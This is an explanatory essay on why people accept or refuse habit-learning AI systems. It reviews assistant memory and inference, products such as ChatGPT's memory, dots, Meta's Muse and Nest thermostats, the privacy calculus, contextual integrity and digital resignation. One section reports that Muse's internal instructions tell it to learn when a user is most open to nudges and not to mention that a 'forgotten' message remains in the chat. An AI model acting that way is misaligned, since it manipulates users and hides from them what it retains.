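# Why people accept or refuse AI systems that learn their habits

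## What habit-learning systems record, infer and predict

A habit-learning system is software that records a person's behaviour over time and uses the record to predict what that person will do or want. Examples include a thermostat that warms the house before its owner gets up, a chatbot that remembers a user's vegetarian diet when discussing recipes, and a newer kind of assistant that reads a user's email and starts tasks without being asked. All of them depend on personalisation, which means changing what a service shows or does based on what it has learned about each user.

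People respond very differently to AI systems that learn their habits. One person connects an email account on the first day, another switches the learning off, and a third never looks at the settings and so gets the maker's defaults. The question is what people gain from being predicted, what they feel is taken from them, and how they decide. Knowing what these systems do with recorded behaviour helps answer it, because someone who is happy with one part of the process may object strongly to another.

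### From a sick-leave email to a prediction

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, begin with a woman called Alice who asks an assistant built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, to help her write a short email asking her manager for sick leave. She has not described her job, her health or how she gets on with the manager, but a suitably prompted model can infer something about all three.

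The process begins with a record, which in this case is the user's messages. In a fuller version of the example, she also mentions that she woke up with a fever again and that she can send a client handoff tonight. The system first extracts plain facts from the messages, such as that she wants help with a sick-leave note, that the fever has come back, and that she has offered to finish the handoff. It links each fact to the message it came from. When an assistant stores these facts and brings them back in later conversations, they form its memory of her.

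In a second pass, the model infers from those facts that she may feel pressure to work while ill and may have a continuing health problem. Inferences are conclusions that a system draws about a person and that the person never stated. The model estimates its confidence in the inference about work pressure at 78%, and a separate score of 84% estimates how sensitive that inference is likely to be. Monteiro and colleagues use the sensitivity score to decide which inferences a person should look at first, and they warn against treating it as a true measure of how private something is.

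Most of what the model adds comes from general knowledge of workplaces and of how people in various situations tend to write, rather than from the email. The mutual information between the message and the inferred trait is low, meaning that the words alone tell a reader little about the trait. Someone who asks a manager for leave is an employee. Someone who is feverish and still offers to finish work that night probably has a deadline, and may expect a bad reaction to missing it. A new colleague reading the same email might make the same guesses and could be just as wrong, since Alice may be healthy and want a long weekend.

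Repeated evidence strengthens such guesses. The procedure adapts an earlier research design, the general user model, which turns a person's screenshots, notifications and files into statements about that person, each with a level of confidence. As new material arrives, the model looks up related statements and revises them. One sick-leave email would support only a weak guess about Alice's health, but four in one winter, with a pharmacy receipt in the same inbox, would support a much stronger one, even though she had told the assistant nothing about a diagnosis.

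The system then uses this profile to predict what the person will do next. If Alice tends to work through illness, a system that can read her calendar might predict that she will open the client's file this evening. A chatbot waits for her to ask a question, then uses the file to answer. An agent, an AI system that can carry out tasks through other software, could prepare the handoff before she sits down, or send it if she has allowed that. Developers of such agents hope to spare people the work of explaining themselves. Mistakes also do more harm at this stage. A wrong fact in memory produces an odd reply, whereas an agent acting on a wrong prediction might tell a client that Alice is ill.

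### Where consent gets thin

Consent is agreement by someone who knows what they are agreeing to and could have said no. What Alice typed comes closest to meeting that standard. She chose the words and meant the assistant to read them, though she had one email in mind and may not have expected the assistant to keep them afterward.

Much of the behaviour that these systems record never appears in a message. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* describes an OpenAI feature that converts a subscriber's actions on a Mac into memory files, which ChatGPT can later use as context. The feature is off by default. A user who turns it on agrees once to recording in general, and the files then build up from whatever the user does. With such a feature on, an assistant might have a note of how long Alice spent on the client's work that day as well as what she said about it.

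Users often do not know that an assistant has stored information about them. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) distinguishes storage that the user requests from storage that the assistant carries out automatically during a conversation. Most storage seems to be automatic, at least in ChatGPT, where *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found that over 95% of the audited memory entries were saved without an explicit request. Of the seven commercial assistants that *FORGETMENOT* lists as having long-term memory, only Mistral's leaves it off until the user opts in.

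Checking the stored entries is only a partial remedy. Jarin and colleagues opened accounts for invented people with unusual personal details, so that an assistant could learn those details only from the account's conversations. They then questioned five assistants about these details. The memory that users could view contained about 20% fewer personal attributes than the assistants had kept. A user who finds the list harmless has therefore approved most of what the assistant holds, but cannot tell what is missing.

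Inference is the hardest case because people have to agree to a conclusion before it has been drawn. Monteiro and colleagues cite earlier research in which people struggled to anticipate what a language model could work out from their writing, so they insist on separating memory from inference. Alice might be glad for an assistant to remember that she asked for sick leave, but dismayed to find a note that she feels unable to take it. A single "memory" switch does not let her accept the fact and refuse the conclusion. Deleting the fact may also leave the conclusion in place, unless the system has tracked which conclusions came from which facts. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that does this, and used it to show 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own histories.

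An inference about how Alice gets on with her manager is also an inference about the manager, who typed nothing and has no settings to change. Who receives the data or the inference also matters. Alice addressed her request to an assistant, which leaves open whether an advertiser or another app may use what the assistant inferred. This is a practical question because OpenAI has introduced advertisements that draw on the context of a conversation.

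### Three products in late 2026

Google's Nest thermostats are the simplest current example because they learn from one narrow kind of behaviour, the temperature adjustments that people make during the day. The device uses these to improve its heating schedule, according to Google's *Use Smart Schedule on your Nest Learning Thermostat (4th gen)*. It can also change when the night-time temperature starts and ends, and add energy-saving periods. On the Automatic setting it applies the changes itself, and on the Suggestions setting it waits for approval. Owners can also turn the learning off and keep a fixed schedule, according to Google's *Disable learning for the temperature schedule*. The device predicts almost directly from what it records, without needing a theory of the person. Still, a schedule that fits a household well reveals a fair amount about when its members sleep and when they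 are out.

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, a user would say something like "remember I'm travelling to Singapore in July" and the system would save a line. A year later the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that picks out what seems worth keeping from past chats. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, published in 2026, announced a stronger version that combines material from many conversations and keeps it up to date, so that "you're going to Singapore in July" becomes "you went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

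In one OpenAI demonstration, ChatGPT is asked to plan a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, it suggests the usual sights. With memory, it plans the trip around wildlife photography, specifies a hotel with strong air conditioning, and gives the city's open-air food courts only a qualified recommendation because this user dislikes cramped seating. The request mentioned none of these preferences. OpenAI also counts implicit preferences as part of memory, such as a wish for local options inferred from "I live near San Francisco." A product's memory page may therefore mix what the user said with what the system inferred.

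According to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026), ChatGPT's standard model now draws on users' uploaded files and, if connected, their Gmail, as well as past chats. Users can see some of the context behind a personalised answer, correct or delete old memories, and hold temporary chats that neither use memory nor add to it. A summary page shows the main points of what ChatGPT has gathered about them.

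Personal agents go furthest, since they act without waiting for a request. OpenAI's are called dots. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reports that they can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. OpenAI launched them in September 2026 for subscribers paying $100 a month and extended them on 2 December to those paying $20. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices a recently bought television on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The dot needs information about the purchase, and it has to keep checking the price and infer that the user would like the money back. Users can set rules for what a dot may do on its own, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots*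 (2026).

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, released a rival called Muse in the same month, and it had passed 5 million downloads by early October. TIME's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) gives the fullest account of how Muse learns, based on the agent's internal instructions. Every hour Muse updates its files on the user and on people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, some of whom do not use Muse. The files include how the user met these people, what they have in common and what they have quarrelled about. Muse is instructed to infer goals the user has not stated and to work out which prompts get results. One example in the instructions is a user who responds better to short nudges after 10 PM.

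A Meta spokesperson did not dispute these findings, and told TIME that users decide how much access Muse gets and can tell it to forget particular things. Even after Muse forgets something, the original message may stay in the chat, and Muse is instructed not to mention this. Meta says it does not share the data with its advertising system. It does collect lessons from many users' agents to improve the product, after the agents have removed names and other identifying details. Those lessons can include when nudges are most persuasive.

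### Gains, losses and decisions

Users mostly gain time and money, and they can usually identify these gains. In ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026), early users of Muse said it found and cancelled subscriptions they had forgotten and negotiated a lower internet bill. Others had it return purchases or deal with unpaid parking tickets. The usual benefit of chatbots is smaller but more frequent, since people do not have to explain their circumstances again in each new chat.

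The word "privacy" covers several different complaints. Tate Jarrow, a cybersecurity consultant, wrote that he would not trust Meta with such access given its record of handling user data. Patrick Wardle, a specialist in the security of Apple devices, objected to the access itself. He advised people not to install the agent because an attacker who got into it could take over everything it reaches. Axios reports that not everyone wants a chatbot whose memory persists. The instruction about late-night nudges suggests another worry, that a system that learns when a person is easiest to prompt can use that information to influence them, even if the data is secure.

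These complaints call for different remedies. Encryption, which Meta says it plans to offer Muse users, would address much of Jarrow's complaint by preventing the company from accessing the data. It would do less for Wardle's, since an agent has to read an inbox to work on it, and it would not change the nudges.

People rarely settle all this in one decision. They may accept a default without noticing it, then face a series of small choices as a product asks for more. Voorhees (2026) describes such a series in *OpenAI's Dots*. His dot began with its own virtual computer and no access to anything else, and asked for permission to use other tools only when a task needed them. He found the requests well paced and grew comfortable letting it do more. He is a technology reviewer who enjoys automation, so his ease may not be typical. But anyone would meet the choices in much the same order. Each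 request comes with a task the user wants done, while any harm would come later and depend on who got hold of the data.

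## The privacy calculus: acceptance as a weighing of benefit against risk

The privacy calculus is the best-known account of how people weigh a present convenience against a possible later harm. According to this theory, people disclose data when they expect the benefits to outweigh the privacy risks. Researchers developed it to explain what people reveal offline, and later applied it to shopping, social networks and personalised services.

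### From a "calculus of behavior" to an online survey

Robert Laufer and Maxine Wolfe wrote about a "calculus of behavior" in 1977. As Dienlin and Metzger (2016) summarise the idea in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for SNSs*, a paper on social network sites, people weigh the risks and benefits of disclosing personal information by the consequences they expect for themselves. Since nobody can know those consequences in advance, people rely on experience, intuition and impressions.

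According to *Rethinking the Trade-Off* (Peng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), a review of 119 studies of the privacy calculus, Laufer and Wolfe saw two sources of this uncertainty. People cannot be sure how well they will be able to manage the information later, and they cannot foresee how society and technology will change. Someone who posted restaurant reviews in 2010, for example, could hardly have considered what a language model might later infer from them.

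Culnan and Armstrong (1999) gave the theory its present name in *Information Privacy Concerns, Procedural Fairness, and Impersonal Trust*. They wanted to know when customers would let a company use their personal information to build profiles of them. They reasoned that shoppers need a substitute for personal trust because they don't know the staff who will handle their data and can't supervise them. They proposed that fair procedures for protecting privacy could be that substitute.

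Their results supported the idea. When customers had no explicit assurance that the company followed fair practices, those with greater privacy concern, meaning a general worry about how organisations collect and use personal data, were less willing to share. When the company gave that assurance, concern was no longer related to willingness. Concern therefore seems to have been at least partly a worry about how the company would behave, which the promise relieved. But customers were responding only to the promise, so a company that secretly broke its own rules would presumably have reassured them just as well.

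Dinev and Hart (2006), in *An Extended Privacy Calculus Model for E-Commerce Transactions*, asked 369 people about their intention to give the personal information that internet purchases require. They analyzed the opposing influences on that intention in one statistical model. Perceived risk and privacy concern lowered it, while trust in the internet and personal interest in what it offered raised it. Together, trust and interest could outweigh the perceived risk.

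This version changed what people were assumed to weigh against the benefits. Laufer and Wolfe had included uncertainty about the world, such as the direction technology would take. Dinev and Hart measured only what was in the respondent's mind, namely beliefs about risk and degree of concern, and Peng and colleagues report that most later researchers did the same. The theory therefore concerns perceived risks, and people can weigh those carefully and still be badly wrong about the real ones.

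### The formula, with a thermostat

A single inequality can express the theory. A person accepts when

B − (p × H) − d > 0

B is the expected benefit compared with the next best option, p is the person's estimate of the probability of harm, and H is the size of that harm. The product pH is the expected harm. It corresponds to perceived risk, which is a person's estimate of how likely and how bad the harm from one particular disclosure would be. The last term, d, is any dislike of being observed, whether or not harm follows.

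Suppose a household is deciding whether to let a thermostat learn when everyone is out. It expects the learning to save $60 a year more than a schedule set by hand, and it values not having to program the schedule at $20, so the benefit B is $80. The worst outcome it can think of is that a burglar gets hold of the pattern of absences. It puts the loss at $4,000 and the chance at 1% a year, which makes the expected harm $40. It would also pay $25 a year simply not to have a device tracking its comings and goings. The net benefit is 80 − 40 − 25, or $15, so the household accepts.

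| What the household believes | Benefit | Chance of harm | Size of harm | Expected harm | Dislike of observation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting beliefs | $80 | 1.0% | $4,000 | $40 | $25 | +$15, accept |
| The maker has had a data breach | $80 | 1.5% | $4,000 | $60 | $25 | −$5, refuse |
| The maker is unusually careful | $80 | 0.5% | $4,000 | $20 | $25 | +$35, accept |
| After the breach, the device keeps only recent records | $80 | 1.5% | $3,000 | $45 | $25 | +$10, accept |
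| A hand-set schedule would save nearly as much | $40 | 1.0% | $4,000 | $40 | $25 | −$25, refuse |

A household accepts when p is below (B − d) ÷ H, here 55 ÷ 4,000, or just under 1.4%. One that thinks the chance of harm is 10 in 1,000 accepts, and one that thinks it is 14 in 1,000 refuses. Hardly anyone could justify choosing one of those estimates over the other. Two neighbours with the same thermostat, the same savings and almost the same opinion of the manufacturer can therefore decide differently, and one of them can change their decision after reading a single news story.

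The benefit is uncertain too, since the thermostat may save less than its maker advertises. *Consumers' Privacy Calculus* (Beke, Eggers and colleagues, 2022) accounts for this by combining good and bad consequences with people's uncertainty about them. For example, a driver who accepts tracking by a car insurer in the hope of a discount does not yet know what the record will show.

All the amounts in the example are the decision-maker's own gains and losses. The thermostat also records the movements of a lodger or a teenage child, but their losses count only if the owner cares about them. Peng and colleagues point out that most studies of the calculus have the same limit, because they look at people who disclose information about themselves. The calculus is much less useful for understanding people who appear in Muse's files but never installed Muse.

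### Where trust and control come in

Trust mainly affects p, the household's estimate of the chance of harm. That estimate depends on how likely the record is to reach someone who would misuse it, and how likely the misuse is to do damage. If the household puts these at 20% and 5%, p is 1%. If news of a breach raises the first estimate to 30%, p rises to 1.5% and the household refuses, even though its second estimate is still 5%. Fair procedures, the condition that Culnan and Armstrong studied, lower p.

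Dinev and Hart instead gave trust its own place in their model, as a factor that offsets perceived risk. If trust has its own effect, people will share even harmless data more readily with a company they like, whereas a company's reputation should make no difference to whether they share such data if trust matters only because it lowers p.

Perceived control can affect several of these terms. A button that deletes old records reduces H, because a thief would get a week's worth of absences rather than a year's. A setting that keeps the data from other companies reduces p, and being able to pause the recording may reduce d. People weigh the control they believe they have, which may differ from what the setting does. The Nest thermostat's Suggestions setting, for example, gives the owner a say over the heating, but the device still has to record adjustments to make suggestions. An owner who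 feels more in charge may lower p without good reason.

Kobsa, Cho and Knijnenburg (2016), in *The effect of personalization provider characteristics on privacy attitudes and behaviors*, tested such beliefs with real disclosures. They had 390 people install a prototype phone app that gave recommendations. They told some that Amazon provided the personalisation, some that a fictitious company with no reputation did, and others that it took place on the user's own phone or in the cloud.

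Amazon's name helped mainly with people who had little privacy concern and little confidence in their ability to protect themselves. The phone-based version also improved attitudes among concerned and confident people, while the cloud version did not work well with anyone. A company can apparently lower p through its name or its product's design, but the name does less for the people who are hardest to persuade. Since only the description varied, the experiment also shows how much acceptance can depend on a claim that users cannot easily check.

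People can also exercise control after they accept a system. Dienlin and Metzger surveyed a representative sample of Americans about disclosure on Facebook and what they call self-withdrawal, such as deleting posts. Expected benefits predicted how much people disclosed better than privacy concern did, but concern was the better predictor of how much they withdrew. Confidence in managing one's privacy also predicted withdrawal. Treating acceptance as a single yes-or-no decision misses this pattern. Someone may turn on a thermostat's learning despite privacy worries, then clear its history every month because of them.

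### Minding what happens next, or minding being watched

The term p × H represents objections to the consequences of disclosure, and d represents objections to disclosure itself. A household that minds only the consequences would be happy with a thermostat whose records could never leak, be sold or be used against the household. A household that minds disclosure itself would still object to the thermostat recording when nobody was home.

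We can tell them apart by imagining that no harm could occur. With p at zero, the household in the example comes out $55 ahead, because only its $25 dislike of observation counts against the $80 benefit. A neighbour who would pay $90 to avoid being tracked would still refuse. Encryption, burglary insurance and heavy fines for leaks would not change the neighbour's mind, but a thermostat that worked without keeping a record might.

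Laufer and Wolfe's version counts the future consequences of disclosure, so it has no obvious place for the neighbour. Some economic models have the opposite gap, because they treat privacy as simply secrecy and protection from unwanted observation and leave out what happens when the first company to hold the data passes it on. *Secondary Market Monetization and Willingness to Share Personal Data* presents results that challenge these models. Someone may be comfortable with a thermostat maker knowing the household's hours but object strongly to an insurer buying that information.

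That objection can be hard to place in the formula. If the insurer might raise the premium, it belongs under p × H. But people may also think the sale improper even when it does them no harm, and the usual way to include this is to broaden d to cover any dislike. The theory of contextual integrity deals with such cases directly by judging whether a data flow fits the norms of the setting the data came from.

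### Two paradoxes

The privacy paradox is the reported gap between how strongly people say they care about privacy and how readily they disclose personal information. *Getting the Privacy Calculus Right* (Kezer, Dienlin and Baruh, 2022) traces the phrase to Barry Brown of Hewlett Packard Laboratories, who noticed in 2001 that internet users who worried about privacy gave it up for small rewards such as supermarket loyalty points.

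*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) collects some of the classic results comparing people's privacy concerns with their behavior. In one experiment, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. In another study, people with high and low privacy concern disclosed the same amount in a simulated online shop.

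The result from the simulated shop is harder to reconcile with the calculus than the one from the supermarket. The formula has no term for general concern, so a person can worry a great deal about what companies do with data and still take a supermarket's card because they think a leak from that supermarket is unlikely. The reward was small, though, so the expected harm must have seemed even smaller. In the simulated shop, if concern makes people expect more harm, the concerned group should have disclosed less. Both groups may have thought this particular shop equally safe, but only a measure of their beliefs about it could show that.

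Researchers still dispute how large the privacy paradox is, or whether it exists. In *Does the privacy paradox exist?*, Dienlin and Sun contest a 2020 meta-analysis that found one. Cofone accepts that people behave this way but attributes it to uncertainty about future harm rather than to temptation. People who cannot estimate the risk may therefore disclose information while still valuing their privacy.

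The personalisation-privacy paradox is a different problem, and it matters more for habit-learning systems. Personalisation improves as a system collects more data, but the prospect of collection makes some people hold data back. Kobsa and colleagues credit the name to Awad and Krishnan, who reported in 2006 that the people who most wanted companies to be transparent about data were the least willing to be profiled. If a company builds a detailed page showing what it has learned, the people who most want that page may not sign up anyway.

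The formula helps explain this. People who want transparency probably want it because they expect more harm or dislike observation more. Suppose one such household puts the chance of harm at 1.5% and its dislike of observation at $60, with the benefit still at $80 and the possible loss at $4,000. By its own estimate, accepting the thermostat would leave the household $40 worse off. A clear account of the thermostat's data practices might halve its estimate of the chance of harm, but accepting would still leave it $10 worse off, so it would still refuse.

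Awad and Krishnan's result is compatible with Culnan and Armstrong's finding that an assurance of fair practice removed the difference between concerned and unconcerned customers. Culnan and Armstrong studied how people respond once they have been given an assurance, while Awad and Krishnan studied what kind of people want openness. The reluctance of people who want openness is no evidence that openness fails to reassure them. But Awad and Krishnan's result does rule out using demand for transparency to identify customers who are nearly persuaded.

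### Could any choice count against the theory?

If the household refuses the thermostat, a believer in the calculus can conclude that its dislike of observation must have been more than $40, and if it accepts, that the dislike was less than $40. Nobody measured the dislike beforehand, and the formula has four quantities that can be adjusted to explain one decision, so it can fit whatever people do.

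Knijnenburg, Raybourn and colleagues (2017), in *Death to the Privacy Calculus?*, argue that researchers keep using the calculus to describe decisions that people often make without calculating. A correlation between expected benefit and disclosure does not show that people weighed benefit against risk. People who like a product may share more with it and then rate its benefits highly when a researcher asks.

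They were also worried about software that uses the calculus to make privacy choices for people. Some of the same researchers described a version of this idea in *Privacy Support for the Total Learning Architecture* (Knijnenburg, Cherry and colleagues, 2018). The system would observe a user's behaviour, model their privacy preferences and adjust the settings to match, so it would itself learn users' habits. The circularity could do practical damage here, because software that treats past choices as evidence of what people want may class someone who never found the settings page as content with the settings. The 2018 report accepts that automation brings risks, including manipulation by designers, and recommends keeping users informed and involved.

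It also describes users as "notoriously bad" at weighing privacy risks and benefits. Users can be bad at this only if there is a right answer, so the benefit and the harm must have values that don't depend on what people choose. The critics thus reject the calculus as a description of how people decide, but still use something like it to judge how well they decide.

Defenders of the descriptive theory can best reply by specifying the benefits and risks before people choose and predicting what they will do. If researchers convince one group that the thermostat's maker leaks data, and that group accepts the device as readily as a group that heard nothing, the theory has failed for that decision. It also fails if larger savings do not raise acceptance among people who believe in the savings. Culnan and Armstrong's prediction could have failed too, because privacy concern might still have distinguished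 willing customers from unwilling ones after the assurance.

Kezer and colleagues devised a stricter test. The usual statistical models estimate the effect of benefits and the effect of concern separately, whereas the theory is about the difference between them. They therefore modelled disclosure, Z, as a surface over expected benefits, X, and privacy concern, Y:

Z = b0 + b1X + b2Y + b3X² + b4XY + b5Y² + e

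The b's are weights estimated from the data, and e is the error. If the surface has no curvature, disclosure changes at the rate b1 − b2 as we move from people with low benefits and high concern to people with high benefits and low concern. The calculus requires this rate to be positive. Disclosure changes at the rate b1 + b2 as we move from people who score low on both to people who score high on both. Kezer and colleagues predicted that this second rate would be zero, since the two scores would cancel out.

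They applied the test to three existing data sets, with 344, 561 and 1,131 people. In all three, people disclosed more when benefits exceeded concern. In two of them, though, people who scored high on both benefit and concern disclosed more than people who scored low on both. This contradicts the simplest form of the theory, in which a point of concern cancels a point of benefit. A defender can reasonably reply that points on the two scales need not be equal and that a point of benefit may count for more, but this loosens the theory again after the result is known.

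Even the successful half needs careful interpretation, because b1 − b2 is positive whenever benefits matter, even if concern has no effect and b2 is zero. Kezer and colleagues point out that the data would look like this if people underestimated the risks. To show that people weigh harm against benefit, researchers also have to find that concern itself lowers disclosure.

Studies often find that costs do not significantly predict disclosure. Peng and colleagues think that mismatched measures explain many of these failures. For example, researchers might measure how much people worry about companies collecting data, but then count how many feelings they share with friends, which raises a different privacy issue. Among studies in which costs did not significantly predict disclosure, 66% had a mismatch of this sort, against 32% of the studies in which costs did. This gap gives the explanation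 some support, but about a third of the failures involved measures that did match, and those count against the theory. Peng and colleagues also classified the studies after the results had been reported, so their explanation still needs to be tested in new studies that match the measures from the start.

The privacy calculus has the most trouble explaining influences that should not matter. Kobsa and colleagues list experiments in which disclosure changed with the order of the questions, the look of the website, what other people had disclosed, and the default setting, which applies when the user makes no choice. Some of these can carry information. If most people share something, it may well be safe, and a default may look like a recommendation. To count these influences as part of the weighing rather than as shortcuts, a theorist has to show that they changed what people believed about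 benefit or harm.

Kobsa and colleagues suggest that people's motivation and ability affect how they decide. Those who care about privacy and feel able to manage it examine the relevant facts, much as the calculus describes, while others rely on surface cues such as a familiar name. Their app experiment fits this account, since Amazon's name had the most influence on people with low concern about privacy and low confidence in managing it. Researchers can test this limit on the calculus, because changes in the actual terms of a trade should matter most to people with the motivation and skill to read them.

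## Other explanations of acceptance and refusal

A household can switch on a learning thermostat without weighing the benefits against the privacy risks. Its members may find it normal for a heating company to know when they go to bed, or assume that companies will find out anyway. They may not think about it until they reach a setup screen that mentions it, and the screen's design may then determine their choice. Or they may feel looked after until an incident makes them feel used. Researchers have developed each of these possibilities into an explanation of why people accept or refuse data collection, and each leads to predictions that the privacy calculus does not make.

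### Data that goes where people expect

Helen Nissenbaum's *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (2019) sets out the theory of contextual integrity, which treats privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than as secrecy. In her view, tenants who show a building owner their finances and taxpayers who report their earnings give up no privacy. This removes the trade-off that the privacy calculus assumes, because people lose no privacy when they share information appropriately.

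A flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social setting, such as healthcare, school or friendship. Five parameters describe a flow: the subject (the person the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes. Consent is the most familiar transmission principle, but information can also pass in confidence, by legal order or through a sale.

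Suppose a heating app learns when a woman goes to bed and gets up, and its maker later sells the record to her health insurer.

| Parameter | Heating | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The woman | The woman |
| Sender | The woman, through her thermostat | The thermostat's maker |
| Recipient | The thermostat's maker | Her health insurer |
| Type of information | When to warm the house | Sleep habits, as a sign of health |
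| Transmission principle | She agreed, so that the heating would fit her day | The maker sold the record |

Only the subject stays the same, so the maker would be overlooking the other changes if it argued that she had already shared her sleep times. Nissenbaum similarly points out that ten people who each see a shopper's cart on one of ten occasions do not learn what one company learns by recording all ten.

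If the insurer bound itself never to use the record against her, she should have no objection left if she minds only the consequences, but contextual integrity implies that she would still object. A defender of the privacy calculus can count her dislike of insurers as a cost, but would have to measure such dislikes separately for each recipient. With the five parameters of contextual integrity, a researcher can predict which flows of information will bother people and which far more intimate ones, such as telling a doctor about insomnia, will not.

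The theory also applies to inferences. Nissenbaum describes an insurer that acquires a fitness-tracking company's data and predicts a customer's heart condition from details such as step counts, weight and diet. Businesses commonly assume they may use such a conclusion on the same terms as the raw data. Nissenbaum argues that the norms of medical confidentiality still apply to facts about heart disease, however a company obtained them, and that the raw data may even deserve tighter rules because of what it reveals. This would explain why Alice might accept a stored sick-leave request but not a conclusion about her health.

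One objection is that settled norms may suit whoever had the power to settle them. Nissenbaum accepts that critics may call her trust in them naive. She only presumes in favour of existing norms, then compares the old practice with the new by the interests at stake, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. For example, patients who fear leaks may lie to their doctors or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. But that purpose can also be a reason to send a patient's data to public health officials against the patient's wishes.

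Another objection, which matters more for habit-learning systems, is that the five parameters leave out what the recipient does with the information. When Meta's Muse works out that a user responds best to short nudges late at night, no new party has to receive any information. To get around this gap, the table above includes the purpose in the condition on which the woman agreed. Anupam Datta, who helped to formalise the theory, has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and she is increasingly persuaded.

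Contextual integrity has another weakness as an explanation of people's choices, because they can think a flow of information is improper and still agree to it. Few studies could show how often this happens. *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox* (Herriger, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 179 studies of privacy and newer technologies, including AI, and found that only a small number explicitly defined their questions in line with the five parameters. A question such as "Would you let an app learn when you sleep?" leaves out the recipient and the conditions, so two respondents may answer differently only because they picture different flows.

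### Accepting because refusal seems pointless

Marketers often say that people hand over data because they like what they get in return. In *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2015) tested this with a telephone survey of 1,506 American adults who used the internet. They asked whether three exchanges were fair. Of the respondents, 91% rejected a discount from a company that collected information without the customer's knowledge, 71% rejected free Wi-Fi in return for a shop monitoring what they did online, and 55% rejected a shop building a picture of its customers to improve its service. Only about 4% accepted all three. Yet 43% said they would let their own supermarket record all their grocery purchases in return for discounts.

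Turow and colleagues attribute the gap to resignation, which means accepting data collection because refusal seems pointless, not because the exchange seems fair. In their survey, 58% of respondents met the definition of resigned by agreeing both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online and that they had come to accept having little.

The survey supports part of the argument. Many people who take such deals evidently do not think they are fair, which the calculus leaves out because it is a theory of disclosure. The evidence that resignation leads people to accept is much weaker. Among those who took the discount, 57% were resigned, compared with 58% of the whole sample. Turow and colleagues report a statistical relationship of −0.01 between resignation and taking the discounts, and of 0.56 between belief in trade-offs and taking them.

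A supermarket card may be a poor test of resignation's effect, though, because shoppers can refuse the card and keep their purchases private, and 52% of the respondents said they would. Resignation should matter most where refusing appears to change nothing, for instance when someone considers turning off an assistant's memory but believes the phone's maker and the email provider already have the same information.

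Another result from the survey fits the calculus better than Turow and colleagues allow. When the interviewers spelled out what the supermarket would infer, acceptance fell from 43% to 33% if the inference was whether the shopper tended to buy low-fat food, to 21% if it was the health of the family, and to 19% if it was racial or ethnic background. Turow and colleagues take this as evidence against cost-benefit thinking, because people resisted the trade once they considered its implications. But people who weigh costs should withdraw when the costs become clearer. The fall suggests that many had accepted the discount without picturing the inferences.

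In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) developed the idea into a theory. They define digital resignation as wanting to control the information that companies have about you but feeling unable to, and they argue that routine corporate practices encourage this feeling. Because they also call resignation a rational response, defenders of the calculus can argue that resigned people still weigh harms against benefits. Someone who believes that their data will get out anyway sees little extra harm in one more company collecting it, so a small benefit is enough for them to accept.

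The reply is a good one, but a company or regulator would still expect different things depending on which account it accepted. If resigned people are given a way to refuse that visibly works, many of them should use it, even though the service is no worse and the company no less careful than before. Their acceptance is therefore poor evidence of what they would choose if they had a real alternative.

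Resignation appears to have grown. For *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), the University of Chicago's National Opinion Research Center surveyed 2,014 American adults in autumn 2022. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Americans Don't Understand What Companies Can Do With Their Personal Data* reports that 74% were resigned and only 14% believed companies could be trusted to use their data with their best interests in mind. The earlier survey reached only internet users, by telephone, so the change of method may explain some of the increase. Some chatbot users express the same feeling. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) quotes one user it classes as resigned, who wrote that "data is being harvested no matter what you do". Another said that getting the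 latest technology meant selling one's privacy, which sounds more like accepting a bad trade than resignation.

German research suggests that people may become cynical about privacy because they want to use a service, rather than use it because they are cynical. *Privacy Cynicism* (Hoffmann and Lutz) describes cynicism as a way of coping that lets people rationalise using services despite serious privacy concerns. A man who wants the assistant may tell himself that privacy is hopeless so that he can enjoy it, and he would probably go on using it as before even if he had a reliable off switch. *Data Capitalism and the User* (Grant, 2021), a summary of a later study by Lutz, Hoffmann and Giulia Ranzini, also reports that the German internet users in that study did not think privacy protection entirely futile.

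### Not knowing what one wants

The calculus assumes that people have some idea of how much they value their privacy. Acquisti, Brandimarte and Loewenstein (2015) doubt this in *Privacy and human behavior in the age of information*, a review of experiments and surveys. People rarely know what information companies hold about them or what the consequences will be, and even when they know the consequences, they are often unsure how much they mind. They look for cues, which companies that profit from disclosure can supply.

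In a field experiment, researchers gave shoppers at a mall a gift card for answering a survey. Some received an anonymous $10 card and others a $12 card that linked purchases to their name. All of them could then swap for the other card. Both groups were choosing between $2 and anonymity, so if people weigh benefits against privacy, as the privacy calculus assumes, the card they started with should not have mattered. Yet 52.1% of those who began with the anonymous card kept it, while only 9.7% of those who began with the traceable card gave up $2 to become anonymous.

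Whether a habit-learning system starts with memory on or off is therefore very important. Someone whose assistant has remembered past chats from the first day must give up convenience to get privacy, while someone whose assistant starts with memory off must give up privacy to get convenience. On Facebook, for example, the share of members of one university's network who publicly revealed their high school roughly doubled between 2009 and 2010, after the company changed the default visibility of that field. The company did not change the default for birthdays, and the share showing theirs did not jump.

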